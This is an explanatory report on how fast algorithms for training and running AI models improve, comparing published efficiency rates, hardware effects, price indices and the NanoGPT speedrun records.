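METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a rate of algorithmic progress from it as a by-product of a forecast:

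growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon / γ) − growth in compute

All three growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. The constant γ corresponds to k in the Rosetta Stone formula and measures how strongly compute affects the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown by e^2.62, or roughly 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew 4-fold, better methods accounted for the remaining 3.4-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold from the individual models, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 37.

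Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from only two model families, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and METR had not run its usual evaluation on either. They inferred some of the horizons from ordinary benchmarks and measured the LLaMA ones less carefully than METR normally does. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models. If γ is 0.40 at the frontier, the same calculation gives about 5-fold a year.

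The result is close to the 2024 rate of about 3-fold from perplexity, and Whitfill and colleagues presented the two as consistent. It is harder to reconcile with the Rosetta Stone estimates. Ho and colleagues found that one unit of ability adds 3.69 to the natural logarithm of the time horizon. With that conversion, a γ of 0.454 equals a k of 0.12, the LLaMA 3.1 value, which gave an estimate of 20-fold a year. The two studies therefore nearly agree about how much compute helps, so they must disagree about how fast ability grew. The time horizon METR measured doubled every 7 months over six years, while ability in the Rosetta Stone data has grown 0.55 units a year since 2023, which corresponds to a doubling every 4 months. Putting the faster pace into Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives more than 20-fold a year.

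Much of the gap between 3.5 and 20 therefore comes from the difference in the periods they cover. In Ho and colleagues' own data, the yearly gain in ability appeared to rise from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. But their test for such changes is weak, as it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time in simulated data with no acceleration.

### Different rates for different abilities

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared scores at fixed compute instead. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated a curve on each of six benchmarks for the score that only the best models reach at a given pretraining compute. They fitted the curves to earlier generations and checked them against later ones. On four benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve stayed within 2 per cent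 of the expected share. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up, meaning that the best models scored higher at the same compute.

This is hard to reconcile with a single general rate. If better methods had raised every ability several-fold a year, later models should have broken through all six curves. Part of the stability may come from tests where scores were already near the maximum, but progress is also uneven elsewhere. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, reviewed the estimates in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and found 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year for perplexity and for tests of general and scientific knowledge, but more than 10-fold for mathematics and coding. He settled on about 6.3-fold overall. Such an average depends on how much weight the tests give to mathematics and coding, which tends to be high in newer benchmarks.

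### What the laboratories say

The companies that train the leading models know their own compute and losses, but have published little beyond round numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were equivalent to about a 4-fold increase in compute each year. He contrasted this with the 1.68-fold a year that his former team at OpenAI had reported in 2020, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time. Anthropic's safety policy gave an informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training, without any reasoning.

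Steven Byrnes quoted Amodei's guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and argued that it probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster manages only 40 per cent. If engineers restore it to 60 per cent, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who sees more chips running at the same 60 per cent has already counted the whole improvement as compute. The FLOP needed to train the model have not changed. Amodei's figure is ambiguous because he did not specify a fixed target or a resource for it.

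### The published rates side by side

The table gives every rate as a factor per year, converted from doubling times where necessary. All the rates concern training.

| Estimate | Held constant | Resource | Period | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Training FLOP | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training FLOP | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%, from 4 to 25 months) |
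| Ho and colleagues, 2024, formula | Perplexity | Pretraining FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, direct comparison | Perplexity | Pretraining FLOP | A few years each | 1.7 and 2.0 | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM | Pretraining FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.2 (2.1 after revision) | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task | Training FLOP | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) |
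| Ho and colleagues, 2025, formula | Capability score | Final-run FLOP | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 (three families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Band of capability scores | Final-run FLOP | 2023–2025 | 10 (median) | 2–400 (range) |
| MIRI, measured | Level on an index of ten tests | Mostly pretraining FLOP | 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | None |
| MIRI, overall view | Level already reached | Training FLOP | 2025–2026 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
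| Lifland | Mixed tests | Training FLOP | Recent years | 6.3 | None |
| Amodei | Not specified | Not specified | 2025 | 4 | None |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | General ability | All training compute | Recent years | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The two direct-comparison rows by Ho and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on the target. In both years, they matched old models with newer ones that needed less training compute. The factor was about 2 when they matched on perplexity and about 10 when they matched on capability scores. Perplexity leaves out the gains from post-training and much of the benefit of data chosen for particular tasks, while benchmark scores include both. Some of the difference may also arise because the capability estimate covers a later period.

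Reports often quote these numbers without the information in the middle columns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency, citing a 2024 study. That matches the interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so it describes pretraining up to 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes 3- to 60-fold as if the two ends were competing estimates of one quantity, but they estimate different quantities. Catch-up is the relevant measure for that paper, which asks how long a legal threshold on training compute stays useful, because the concern is that others will reproduce a dangerous model with less compute. The compute needed to match a model that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^24 in about four years at 3-fold a year, or a little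 over one year at 60-fold.

Forecasts of how fast the best models will improve must use the frontier rate, because distilling an existing model cannot push the frontier forward. Tadepalli modelled self-accelerating research with compute and human staff fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 85 per cent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates, but in none of those with the slowest fifth.

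## How can algorithms that ran on different hardware be compared?

Most published rates are based on FLOP counts, because a multiplication is the same operation on a chip from 2012 as on one from 2026. But training and running models also uses other resources, and a method that saves one resource may use more of another.

| Resource | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Moving data, idle time, the precision of the numbers |
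| Time on a named machine | Everything that delays the result | How the method would run on any other machine |
| Chip-hours | Time multiplied by the number of chips | Differences between one chip and another |
| Memory | The most data held at once | How long the run takes |
| Energy | Electricity used | Whether the method or the chip saved it |
| Money | What the buyer pays | The seller's costs and profit |

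### Counting FLOP

Two people can count the operations in the same training run and get totals that differ by a factor of two. Neural networks mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because many chips do both in a single instruction. Others count them as two, as in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

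Hernandez and Brown seem to have counted each multiply-add as one operation, since their 0.77 billion FLOP per image for AlexNet is close to the network's roughly 0.7 billion multiply-adds. This probably explains most of the gap between their figure for AlexNet's training run and the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used, which is 1.8 times as large. If so, the 78-fold gain from combining the larger AlexNet figure with Hernandez and Brown's EfficientNet figure mixes two conventions, and Hernandez and Brown's own 44-fold gain is the better number. The choice doesn't affect the ratio within a study that sticks to one convention, because the factor of two cancels.

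When a developer publishes only the number of chips and the length of the run, researchers estimate the compute backwards:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed used

The last term, the share of peak performance the chips achieve, is usually a guess. A thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for ten days, could perform at most 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent of peak they would perform 2.6 × 10^23, and at 50 per cent, 4.3 × 10^23. Any error in this share carries over into the compute-equivalent gain.

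A FLOP count also does not account for numerical precision. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and peak speed roughly doubles each time the length halves. Developers had to invent methods to keep training stable with short numbers, and those methods make a given chip several times faster without lowering the FLOP count. For example, the chip maker AMD (2026) used a 4-bit training recipe for two language models in a June 2026 speed benchmark.

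### Fewer operations and a longer wait

Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. As a rough model, suppose that a chip fetches and calculates at the same time, so that a run takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (FLOP / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

In an invented example, two methods reach the same loss. The dense method needs 2 × 10^18 FLOP and moves 2 × 10^15 bytes. The sparse method does half the arithmetic, but its data is scattered around memory, so it moves 6 × 10^15 bytes. An old chip performs 10^14 FLOP per second and moves 10^12 bytes per second. A new one performs 10^15 FLOP per second and moves 2 × 10^12 bytes per second.

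| Method | Chip | Arithmetic (seconds) | Memory traffic (seconds) | Time taken (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Old | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse | Old | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Dense | New | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sparse | New | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The sparse method needs half as many FLOP as the dense method on either chip. It is twice as fast on the old chip but takes 50 per cent longer on the new one, where it runs at only a third of the chip's peak speed. Between the two chips, arithmetic became ten times faster but memory only twice as fast. Someone who reran both methods on the new chip would wrongly conclude that the sparse method was never worth using.

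Unstructured pruning, an example from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), deletes the individual connections that matter least in a network. It shrinks networks very successfully, but the chips and low-level software of the time could not take advantage of the missing connections.

A chip's peak speed can be a poor guide to how fast it runs models, as well as to how fast it trains them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by FLOP per second. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

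Memory usually matters as a limit, because a run that doesn't fit on one chip has to be spread over several, which then spend time exchanging data. Developers can avoid this by discarding intermediate results during training and recomputing them in the backward pass. This raises the FLOP count, so a method that uses more FLOP may be the only one that fits. Energy use includes the energy spent moving data, which a FLOP count leaves out. But a newer chip uses less energy for the same method, so an energy saving measures algorithmic progress only if the chip stays the same.

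### How chips favour some algorithms

Researchers design methods for the chips they have. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the general-purpose processors (CPUs) of the time were slow at this. A CPU carries out its instructions more or less in order and fetches data through one narrow channel to memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for games and animation, do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later,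 another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Some of that saving came from better ways of dividing the work among the GPUs, so the chips do not account for all of it.

Specialised chips can also make it harder for new ideas to succeed. Capsule networks, a design from 2017 meant to handle rotated objects better than ordinary image classifiers, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. Designing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, according to Hooker, so chip makers prefer to optimise for methods that already have commercial users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for transformers may also hold back text diffusion, in which a language model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

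Hooker acknowledged that nobody can observe how a neglected idea would have done on hardware designed for it. Capsule networks might have lost even on such hardware. But her examples show that a comparison on today's chips can underrate an old method.

The LSTM is the most important case for estimates of algorithmic progress. It processes tokens in order, which leaves much of a modern GPU idle and adds hours but not FLOP. The transformer's gain over the LSTM is therefore probably larger in hours than in FLOP, and the gain in hours should grow as chip makers design more chips around transformers. Both figures are valid, but the one in hours combines the effect of a better algorithm with that of a better fit to the chip.

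One way to limit the effect is to ban specialised chips. The Hutter Prize requires entries to run on a general-purpose CPU and scales the time limit by the processor's benchmark score. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, explained the CPU rule as a way to avoid the hardware lottery, since general-purpose machines introduce less bias. That may be true for many methods, but a CPU rule still favours some algorithms, though different ones from those that specialised chips favour. In Hooker's account, the dominance of CPUs held neural networks back for decades.

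### Running old and new software on old and new machines

A more direct approach is to run the old and the new software on both the old and the new machine. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for programs that solve satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true by setting its variables to true or false. Researchers have held contests for SAT solvers since the early 1990s, and the format of the problem files has hardly changed, so old programs can still read new problems.

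Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, a Pentium III from 1999 and a machine with Intel Xeon processors from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each one solved.

| Solver | Year | Machine from 1999 | Machine from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
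| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers on the old machine solved about 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Both groups solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of a group's three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that two decades of better algorithms had helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

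Better solvers also made more difference on better hardware. Old solvers on the old machine averaged 53 problems, and new solvers on the new machine averaged 191. Switching to new solvers adds 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one. Switching to the new machine adds 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the 138 extra problems between hardware and software. Averaging over the two possible orders, as Shapley values do, attributes 76 of them, or 55 per cent, to better solvers.

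Individual solvers differed even more. With twenty years of better hardware, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. The three modern solvers ranked in opposite orders on the two machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 contest, came first on the new machine and last on the 1999 one, where it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily for modern chips.

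The choice of problems affects the result too. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and the most recent contest problems because some were too large for the old machine. New solvers on new hardware would have had their greatest advantage on those large problems. The chosen set came from contests in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used it to tune their solvers, which probably favoured the modern ones.

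Getting old software to run was hard. The source code of the solver siege seems to be lost, and another solver from the period would not run on any modern system. Fichte and colleagues ran old solvers as 32-bit programs because 64-bit builds often crashed or solved fewer problems, which would have made the old solvers look worse than they were.

Chess engines suit the same design because old programs can play new ones directly and the results convert to Elo ratings. Testers can also imitate an old machine by giving an engine less thinking time on a new one, although this doesn't reproduce the old machine's smaller memory. For large language models, half of the combinations of algorithm and hardware can't be tested. Old networks can run on new chips, but the largest modern models would have taken far too long to train on 2012 chips.

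The SAT test also cannot produce a compute-equivalent gain, because it fixes the time limit and counts the problems solved. To get one, researchers would have to run the old solvers until they caught up, which could take impractically long on some problems.

### MLPerf and AlgoPerf

Two benchmarks with similar names take opposite approaches to the hardware problem. The industry consortium MLCommons runs both.

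MLPerf Training keeps the tasks and the required quality constant while the machines vary. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes it as measuring "how fast systems can train models to a target quality metric". insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) calls these full-system tests, because the time depends on the chips, the network between them and the software. In the main division, entrants must train the same reference model in nearly the same way, so a faster time mostly reflects better hardware and engineering and is weak evidence of better learning methods.

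Entrants also choose how many chips to use, so comparing times alone can be misleading. The table compares results that the chip maker NVIDIA listed in November 2025 and June 2026. Llama 3.1 405B and 8B are language models with 405 billion and 8 billion parameters, and FLUX.1 generates images. The tests take minutes because they cover only a short stretch of training.

| Task | November 2025 | June 2026 | Change in time | Change in chip-minutes |
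|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 minutes, 5,120 chips | 7.07 minutes, 8,192 chips | −29% | +13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 minutes, 512 chips | 4.46 minutes, 1,024 chips | −14% | +72% |
| FLUX.1 | 12.5 minutes, 1,152 chips | 17.1 minutes, 512 chips | +37% | −39% |

The record time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by 29 per cent, but the run used more chip-minutes because it was only 1.4 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips. FLUX.1 took longer but used far fewer chip-minutes. Chip-minutes are a fairer measure than run time, but only the Llama 3.1 405B row compares chips of the same generation. The FLUX.1 entry moved to a newer chip, and the entry for the 8B model moved back to an older one. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the newer system trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the older one with the same number of chips.

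MLCommons also changes the tasks as the field moves on. In June 2026, it added two mixture-of-experts language models (MLCommons, 2026). Changing tasks keeps the benchmark relevant but shortens the series of results for any single task.

AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters (such as AdamW), on fixed hardware and tasks. Dahl and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), arguing that progress on training algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing standard way to compare them. Entrants cannot change the network or the data, so AlgoPerf does not measure gains from new architectures such as the transformer.

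The organisers judge each entry on how quickly it trains a network to a required quality on several tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. They calculate the share of tasks on which the entry's time was within a given factor of the fastest. They repeat this for a range of factors and combine the shares into a single score. This score favours an algorithm that is consistently fast over one that wins a single task and fails the rest.

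Tuning is the hardest part to make fair, because an algorithm can look excellent if its developers spend enough compute finding the right settings. AlgoPerf therefore has two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit a range of settings for the organisers to try, which must be the same for every task. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must choose its own settings, and each run may take three times as long. The organisers also draw extra tasks at random from variants of the standard ones, to stop entrants from fitting their algorithms too closely to the tasks they know.

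*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses the first AlgoPerf competition. The winner under external tuning used Distributed Shampoo, which takes into account how parameters affect one another, whereas Adam treats each parameter separately. Its steps take more computation than Adam's, but it needed few enough of them to train faster overall. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won under self-tuning. AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, both measure time on fixed hardware, so their results also depend on how well each algorithm suits that hardware.

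### Prices

The price of using a model depends on several factors at once:

price of a task = tokens × FLOP per token × cost of a FLOP × markup

Suppose the price of some task falls 10-fold in a year, while the cost of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.3 and competition forces sellers to cut their prices from four times cost to twice cost. Better methods account for a factor of 10 / (1.3 × 2), or about 3.8. Correcting for the chips but not for the markup would overestimate this factor as 7.7.

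Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these factors in *The Price of Progress*. They collected prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, then estimated how fast the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

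They assumed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sell at close to the cost of computing. The fall in their prices should then mostly reflect better chips and methods, not changes in markups. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90 per cent intervals.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | The same, adjusted for cheaper chips | All open-weight models, unadjusted |
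|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues used the adjusted column to estimate algorithmic progress in running models at about 3-fold a year. They assumed that the hardware cost of a fixed result falls by 30 per cent a year, but their source reports that performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent, which lowers the cost by 23 per cent. Correcting this small error gives estimates of about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold a year. The choice of models affects the estimate much more. Across all open-weight models, the price of a fixed score on the science questions fell by only 1.2-fold a year, and the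 interval includes no fall.

They also cited as support a finding by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that energy efficiency on constant hardware rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. If that took two years, the gain was about 1.8-fold a year, which suggests slower progress than 3-fold a year.

Markups probably affected the prices of some closed models. The price of getting a middling score on the science questions dropped suddenly for models overall but not for open-weight models, and Gundlach and colleagues suspected that competition caused the drop.

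The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models are larger and generate far more text before they answer. At a constant price, the improvement over time on the science questions was about half as large.

Counting tokens instead of dollars can overstate progress. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI compared models that reached the same score on FrontierMath. The first, in April 2025, used about 43 million output tokens, and a later one, in December, used about 5 million. The cost fell only about 3-fold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A bigger model may need fewer tokens but uses more FLOP for each.

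Other studies find much faster and much slower price falls. In September 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models and amounts of reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices across the whole market, as a statistics office would, and found that they had fallen about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold.

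Zhu compared two kinds of price index using more than 21,000 list prices. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, a gain that this index misses. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on capability each month and tracks the price of a fixed capability. This index produced the figure of 40 per cent. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole fall came from buyers getting better models for their money.

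Prices fell in a few steps, when companies released cheap and capable models. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A data error can easily look like another step. The prices for August 2026 came from a different source, and including them raises the estimated fall from 40 to 52 per cent a year. But the median change was zero for models with a price in both July and August, so Zhu ended the series in July.

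The capability scale is less reliable than the prices. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks much as Ho and colleagues had done, then found signs that newer models might have been trained on the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which a hedonic index depends on. The index fell by between 29 and 59 per cent a year, depending on whether the six were included and how Zhu handled errors in the scores. The estimates of 4- to 20-fold a year by Ho and colleagues also depend on distances along a fitted scale, so they have the same weakness.

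These differences explain part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu's index tracks the price of tokens across all models on sale, while Epoch AI's figure tracks the price of completed tasks using only the cheapest models at each level of capability. But following only the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data still gives a fall of just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026. The results did not show whether prices had risen or fallen, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold figure.

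Zhu's index uses only list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers. Sellers may also price below cost to win business, or above it when they have no close rival. The index could therefore fall in a year when neither chips nor algorithms improved.

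## What do speed contests with one target and one machine show?

Prices can fall because of better methods, cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. A speed contest removes the last two factors by giving every entrant the same machine, training text and target, and comparing only run times. In the best-documented contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 nats per token on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set the starting point in May 2024, when his copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

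### The rules

Keller Jordan created the contest, and *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) contains its code, rules and list of records. Entrants may change the network, the batch size, the software and the training algorithm (optimiser), but not the training text, the test text (about 10.5 million tokens from the web collection FineWeb) or the way the text is cut into tokens. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one entrant finished in 2.77 minutes by using a tokeniser with a vocabulary nearly half the size. Jordan and colleagues listed the run separately because it broke the rule on tokens.

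The recorded time excludes compilation, in which the software translates the program into code for the chips. On a first run this takes about seven minutes, several times as long as the training. After the 21st record, the organisers banned a setting that saved three seconds of training but added 25 minutes of compilation, and they began to time ten previously untimed warm-up steps. The same program then took 3.00 minutes instead of 2.93, and 3.01 with a newer version of PyTorch. That difference is larger than the average time saved by each record since then.

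Loss varies between runs of the same program, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. djdumpling (2026), who set a record with two classmates at Yale, reports that ten runs of their program averaged 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The average is 0.00135 below the target, about four times its standard error (0.00105 / √10 = 0.00033), which gives a p-value of about 0.0014. On the same machine, the previous record's program averaged 3.27941 with a standard deviation of 0.00145. It would have failed the test with ten runs and needed roughly 35 to pass.

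The organisers waive this test for changes that affect only the software's speed, since these should not change the loss. Later evidence suggested that records 22 to 25 had probably averaged a loss of 3.281. Jordan attributed this to a change he had made to how numbers were rounded in the last layer, and he let the records stand. In the 2026 program, an error of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 0.4 seconds, or half a per cent of the run.

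### From 45 minutes to 81 seconds

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start | Main change in that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | The Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 | Much longer training sequences |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | 19 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
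| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 | A correction to the output of attention |

The record fell 33-fold in two years, halving about every five months on average. Most of the fall came before January 2025, when the record was halving every two months. From then until May 2026, it halved about every 14 months, after allowing for the change in timing.

### Less training and faster chips

The October 2025 program trained on 0.73 billion tokens, 13.7 times fewer than the 10 billion used by Karpathy's baseline. Training time fell 19-fold, so the program processed each token only about 1.4 times as fast, and most of the gain came from training on fewer tokens. The factor of 1.4 reflects both less arithmetic per token and fuller use of the chips.

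Muon belongs to the first kind. A network stores most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices, and at each step training produces a matrix of suggested changes. Mathematically, this matrix is a sum of separate directions of change, each with its own strength σ, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon evens them out by dividing the matrix by its overall size and then passing every strength through the same formula five times:

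new σ = 3.4445 σ − 4.7750 σ³ + 2.0315 σ⁵

Muon's formula changes the strength of one direction from 0.9 to 0.68 and that of another from 0.1 to 0.71. This almost removes the ninefold difference, and the model learns more from the weak directions. The formula approximates the exact calculation, which would be too slow to be useful. Muon's designers estimate that it reaches the same loss with about two-thirds as much text as its competitors and adds less than 2 per cent to the running time. In its first record, Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

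A change in November 2024 saved even more, cutting the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Karpathy's program had read text in pieces of 1,024 tokens, while the new one read about 64,000 at a time using FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that computes selected patterns of attention efficiently. METR (2026), which classified the first 77 records in April, called this a shallow contribution because the entrant had mostly moved the program to a newly released library.

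Other records made better use of the machine and left the training almost unchanged, so their gains would not show up in a FLOP count. Storing the network's intermediate values as 16-bit numbers cut the time from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. Three records in May 2025 improved the exchange of data between the eight chips and together cut the time by 1.6 per cent. The next record, in July, cut it by 2.4 per cent just by upgrading PyTorch.

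The May 2026 record is an example of using a lower loss to shorten a run. The output of attention includes a part that repeats what the model already holds about the current token. djdumpling and the two classmates subtracted this part, with a separate learned strength for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. On their test machine, dropping the steps saved 1.64 seconds and the extra arithmetic added 1.09 seconds, so the run was 0.55 seconds faster. Without the subtraction, training for 30 fewer steps missed the target, with an average loss of 3.283.

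### Why the records slowed

The early entrants were largely catching up with published research. METR attributed the 31-fold speed-up to March 2026 to ideas that entrants imported directly (6.7-fold), adapted (3.0-fold) or invented (1.6-fold). The first Muon record gave a 1.26-fold gain, which leaves less than 1.3-fold for all the other inventions. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those since January 2025, but the newer records brought much smaller speed-ups.

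The short run also rules out some methods. djdumpling tried several optimisers that average over thousands of steps, but these averages cannot settle in a run of about 1,450. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them during training made the steps faster, but the software had to recompile at every change of length, which took more time than the faster steps saved. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a 45-minute run, but it is now several times what a typical new record takes off the previous time. Entrants who replace a component must also beat one that others have spent months tuning for this target.

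The record time fell by about a fifth between January and October 2025, and by almost two-fifths in the next five months. It fell faster in the second period mainly because entrants set more records, 36 compared with 20. The average gain per record was between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent in both periods.

In a separate study published in July, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors to estimate how much work each gain takes. Their answers implied about 16 hours for each 1 per cent cut in time, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. Going from 3.01 minutes to 81 seconds takes about 80 successive cuts of 1 per cent, or some 1,300 hours by this estimate. The effort per record also seemed to have stayed about the same, which surprised METR, since easy improvements should run out first. But the estimate of effort relies on two people's recollections and a language model's guesses, so it could easily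 miss a moderate rise.

### Contests with other limits

Related contests fix different things, and so measure different kinds of progress.

| Contest | Held fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, small track | Loss of 3.28, text, eight H100 chips | Time |
| NanoGPT speedrun, medium track | Loss of 2.92, text, eight H100 chips | Time |
| NanoGPT speedrun, optimiser track | Loss of 3.28, text, network | Training steps |
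| CIFAR-10 speed contests | Accuracy on small images, one machine | Time |
| Parameter Golf | 16-megabyte file, ten minutes on eight H100 chips, text | Bits per byte |

CIFAR-10 runs take seconds, so entrants can test many ideas quickly. Jordan and his collaborators worked out much of Muon's design this way, including the fifth-power formula and the use of 16-bit numbers to compute it, before they used Muon on language models.

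In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, held from 18 March to 30 April 2026, entrants trained the best language model they could within limits on time and file size. The file could be at most 16 megabytes and had to contain the training code and the compressed parameters. Sixteen megabytes hold about 16 million parameters at 8 bits each or 32 million at 4 bits, so storing parameters compactly helped as much as designing a good network. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Mintlify, a new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats. The best score on the tracking site CodeSOTA is 1.0565 bits per byte, about 14 per cent below the baseline's 1.2244.

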